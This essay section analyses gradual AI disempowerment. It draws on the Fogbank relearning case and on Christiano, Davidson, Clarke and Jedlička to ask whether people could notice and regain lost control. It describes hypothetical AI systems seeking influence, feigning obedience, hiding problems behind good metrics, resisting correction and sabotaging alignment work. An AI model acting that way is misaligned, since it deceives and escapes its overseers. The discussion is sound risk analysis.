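In at least one well-documented case, a government relearned how to make something it considered essential. Fogbank is the code name for a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, needed more Fogbank to renew the W76. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, the plants that made the material had closed in the 1990s. NNSA had kept few records of how it was made in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left.

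NNSA recognized the risk when the program began in 2000. It planned to build a new plant, practise in a small pilot plant that had survived, and consider an easier substitute. It soon dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other programs, and resumed only in 2004. The new plant opened about a year after its target date of March 2005. In March 2007, NNSA found problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time. NNSA completed the first renewed warhead in September 2008, a year late.

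The cost overrun was $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on fixing production, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant ready. The total, which excludes construction of the new plant, was about 2 percent of the program's estimated cost of $3.1 billion.

Relearning how to make the material Fogbank took eight years, and GAO blames much of the delay on management. NNSA had estimated it would need two years to test and perfect the process in the new plant, and it was making usable Fogbank by spring 2008, roughly two years after the plant opened. The case is therefore better evidence that organizations put off relearning than that relearning must take eight years.

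NNSA disputed part of this history. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied having forgotten the recipe and said it had faced the normal difficulties of starting complex production from nothing. It agreed that losing experienced staff had made this harder, and described the new Fogbank as at least as good as the old.

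One difficulty in remaking Fogbank shows why good records might not have been enough. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts a 2009 article in a journal of the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, but their product was purer than the original, and the warheads needed the impurity, so they had to change the process to restore it. The original workers had presumably made good Fogbank without recording, and perhaps without knowing, that the impurity mattered. Their successors learned why the old process worked, which they could not have learned from the records alone.

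NNSA also had advantages that people in disempowerment scenarios might lack. Fogbank had not changed since the 1980s, and NNSA could test each new batch against design requirements. The AI system at the battery factory would keep changing its process. If no person had ever understood that process, people would have no human expertise to restore and would have to work out the AI's design through original research.

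The rest of American science and industry was also intact. NNSA drew on its own laboratories and on private companies, and the Navy replaced aging parts in its old warheads while it waited. If many fields had lost their experts at once, each would have had fewer people to turn to. And nobody was trying to stop NNSA, whereas owners, competitors or AI systems might have reasons to resist a town that wanted its factory back.

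People in the future would have the advantage of much better AI than NNSA had. Even in the 2000s, NNSA became confident enough to develop the substitute it had dropped in 2000 because its computer models had improved. Honest AI tutors and researchers might make relearning much faster, if people could tell they were honest.

### Telling true warnings from false ones

To judge a warning about AI, people need a way to check it that does not depend on the AI in question. Christiano makes a similar point about "immune systems", his term for the methods a society uses to suppress influence-seeking. These methods work only while whoever does the suppressing has some advantage in knowledge or reasoning. If AI can outthink people, people have to automate the suppression too, and the systems that do it may themselves start to seek influence. Giving more power to systems that seem trustworthy doesn't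 solve the problem, because it rewards them for seeming trustworthy.

An adviser's track record of warning about distant dangers would build up very slowly. If an adviser gives one serious warning a year, each about a harm ten years away, its users will wait ten years for the first result and nearly thirty for the twentieth. By then its developer will have replaced it many times, and the record will describe a system that nobody uses. Successful warnings are also hard to score. If a town heeds a warning to switch solvents and its groundwater stays clean, residents may never learn whether the old solvent would have polluted it.

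The alternative is to judge each warning on its merits, which takes knowledge of the subject. A society that still had some independent chemists and laboratories could train more chemists, perhaps within ten years. One that had none would have to learn chemistry from the systems it was trying to check, or rebuild the science through experiments, as the first chemists did, which might take generations. The ability to recognize a true warning is therefore probably the hardest of the four to recover once completely lost.

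### Noticing that control is gone

People might also lose control without realizing it. In Part I of *What failure looks like*, Christiano says that there "may not be any discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, many people have a vague sense that something is amiss, but informed observers can reasonably disagree. People do get richer for a while, and the way AI systems gain control looks much like corporate lobbying. The systems also aim to make society appear prosperous, so the economic figures people would consult are among the least likely to alert them.

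This kind of ignorance could end quickly. In Part II, Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They panic and try to respond, but the response depends on the same kind of institutions and may fail in the same way. They have learned the truth without any retraining, but knowing it doesn't help them. Their earlier ignorance mattered because, while it lasted, people lost years in which they could have kept or rebuilt the ability to manage without the machines.

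Leaders could find out sooner whether they can still take back control by practising. For example, a government could order an automated welfare agency to hand one district back to human staff for a month every year. If the agency did not comply, the government would have a clear warning while the stakes were still low. Compliance would be less informative, because a system seeking influence would obey as long as obedience helped it keep its position. The exercise would also keep some staff in practice.

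### When everyone understands and nobody can stop

People could also be stuck even if they understood their situation perfectly. Suppose two rival countries both know that developing AI further will eventually make them lose control. Each year, each country gains 3 points if both stop and 2 if both continue. If only one continues, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Whatever its rival does, a country gains one more point by continuing. Both therefore continue and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both stopped. Teaching them more about AI would not change these payoffs. The blocked shutdown in Christiano's 2021 story and his prediction in the 2019 essay that any state that slows down will rapidly fall behind are much like this.

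In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson points out that such a contest would probably be repeated, which allows stable cooperation. Suppose each country stops for as long as the other does, but if either breaks the bargain, both continue forever. If the rivalry has a 90 percent chance each year of lasting another, keeping the bargain is worth 30 points on average and breaking it is worth 22. If the chance is 20 percent, keeping it is worth 3.75 and breaking it 4.5. Cooperation is therefore much harder in a race that one side could win outright by getting a year ahead.

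As in the 2021 story, each country would also have to understand enough to check that the other had stopped. Davidson, making the best case he can against his own view, adds that governments might refuse a deal that would benefit both sides because they thought the other side had done terrible things, or because enforcing it meant handing military power to AI.

Competition of this kind is not a point of no return by itself, because people could still regain control if they agreed to try. It becomes more dangerous if it lasts until they have lost other things they would need. Clarke describes how this might happen. He lists five mechanisms that could lock in a world run by AI systems pursuing simple proxies:

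1. Anyone who gives up the systems falls behind in the short term.
2. People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions.
3. Observers cannot agree on whether the situation is bad, because the measured results are good.
4. Society comes to depend on the systems, and people lose the skills to replace them.
5. The systems resist correction, because it would lower their scores.

Competition, lobbying and disagreement delay a remedy while dependence on AI grows. Lost skills and resistance from AI could then make the situation permanent. Rohin Shah, commenting on the analysis, agreed that dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect permanent lock-in.

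Loss of comprehension plays a part in several of these mechanisms, but a society can also become dependent on a technology that its engineers understand very well, such as electricity. Clarke asks what would happen if researchers concluded that using electricity would make the long-term future worse. He expects that people would look for ways to modify the grid and for flaws in the research, but would be unlikely to give up electricity, because doing so would destabilize society. With AI, a society could also lose skills. If AI did the work of most doctors and lawyers, society would probably close most medical and law schools to save money.

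How strongly an AI system would resist depends on how general it is. A police system that had to minimize complaints by the end of each day might give better protection to people who didn't complain, but it would have no reason to plan a years-long propaganda campaign. Clarke thinks a more general system could divide its opponents or cut funding for research into better AI.

His historical examples support competition as a rival explanation. Electricity companies kept burning fossil fuels long after scientists agreed that this was changing the climate, because any company that stopped alone would have lost business. The climate damage is irreversible for physical reasons, regardless of what people know.

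The colonization of New Zealand is a closer comparison. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Tribes sold land to the British partly in exchange for guns, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Each tribe gained from trading, but together they gave the settlers a foothold. About 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers, and by 1872 the British had taken much more land through broken agreements, confiscation and war. Competition clearly mattered, but so did misunderstanding. The English text of the treaty gave the British Crown full sovereignty, but most of the chiefs signed a Māori text that gave it something closer to governorship.

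The adoption of farming involved both competition and lost skills. Farming communities grew larger and displaced foragers, even though farming may have made the average person less healthy (scholars disagree about this). Their descendants could not easily go back, partly because they had forgotten how to forage. Relearning would not have been enough, because there were also too many of them to live that way. Clarke considers these precedents far from decisive and suggests looking for cases in which the same mechanisms did not cause lock-in.

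### Whether slow change leaves time to respond

Davidson thinks the slowness of gradual disempowerment is a reason to worry less about it. By the time a violent takeover becomes obvious, it may be too late to resist, but a gradual process would let people understand the problem much better as it developed and respond more effectively than they could today. The incentive to respond would also grow as more people lost power. He therefore favors leaving most of the work on this risk until later.

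Davidson also doubts that AI would stay only somewhat misaligned for long enough. Millions of AIs, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, would work on alignment for years while people gradually lost influence. Reasonably well-aligned AIs would make their successors better aligned, while badly misaligned ones might sabotage the work, and the danger would then be an ordinary AI takeover. He admits that AI could stay somewhat misaligned if it turned out to be very hard to work out what people would want on reflection.

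This argument is good for alignment research but weaker for human understanding, because people still learn at human speed. Making research a hundred times faster would not turn a six-year engineering course into a three-week one. It might make the factory change faster, which would make it harder for engineers to catch up. Extra time also helps only people who know they need it, so postponing the problem until it is better understood relies on people remaining able to recognize it.

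Clarke is unsure whether faster change helps or hurts. It makes people more likely to notice a problem but less likely to fix it in time. If change is too slow, the warning signs may never appear, or people may ignore them. Christiano's 2019 essay adds that a society good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and so may not be alarmed enough to pay for an expensive remedy. Clarke suggests describing likely early warnings in advance and setting up institutions that will respond to them. People could do this while they still understand the systems, which is an argument against Davidson's advice to wait.

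A different objection is that change would not be smooth. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios extend current technical and economic trends and assume that people's attitudes will stay much the same. He calls this technological determinism, meaning that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adjusts. In his view, people's beliefs about AI can change its course before the technology does. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI. That expectation might lead people to restrict AI, speed it up or stop it.

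Jedlička's evidence is mostly historical. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects resistance to AI to be better organized than the earlier revolts because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to form a bloc that defends the technology, so resisters would face opposition from people as well as machines.

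A revolt might force a change of course if people could still run services such as the power grid themselves. If they had already lost that ability, they might have to leave AI in charge of those services even after winning.

There is more hope of recovery if AI spreads unevenly between countries. Jedlička criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that it will spread fairly evenly, and expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt it at different speeds and under different rules. Although he does not draw this conclusion, countries that adopted AI slowly could preserve skills that others had lost. They might fall behind economically, as Christiano predicts, but still have doctors and grid engineers who could teach people elsewhere. This would help only if those countries stayed independent and the skills they had preserved applied to the systems that needed replacing.

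Jedlička does not claim resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that people could still lose control permanently. He also warns against taking too much comfort from the technological dangers societies have escaped so far, since there may be no similar escape from AI more intelligent than people.
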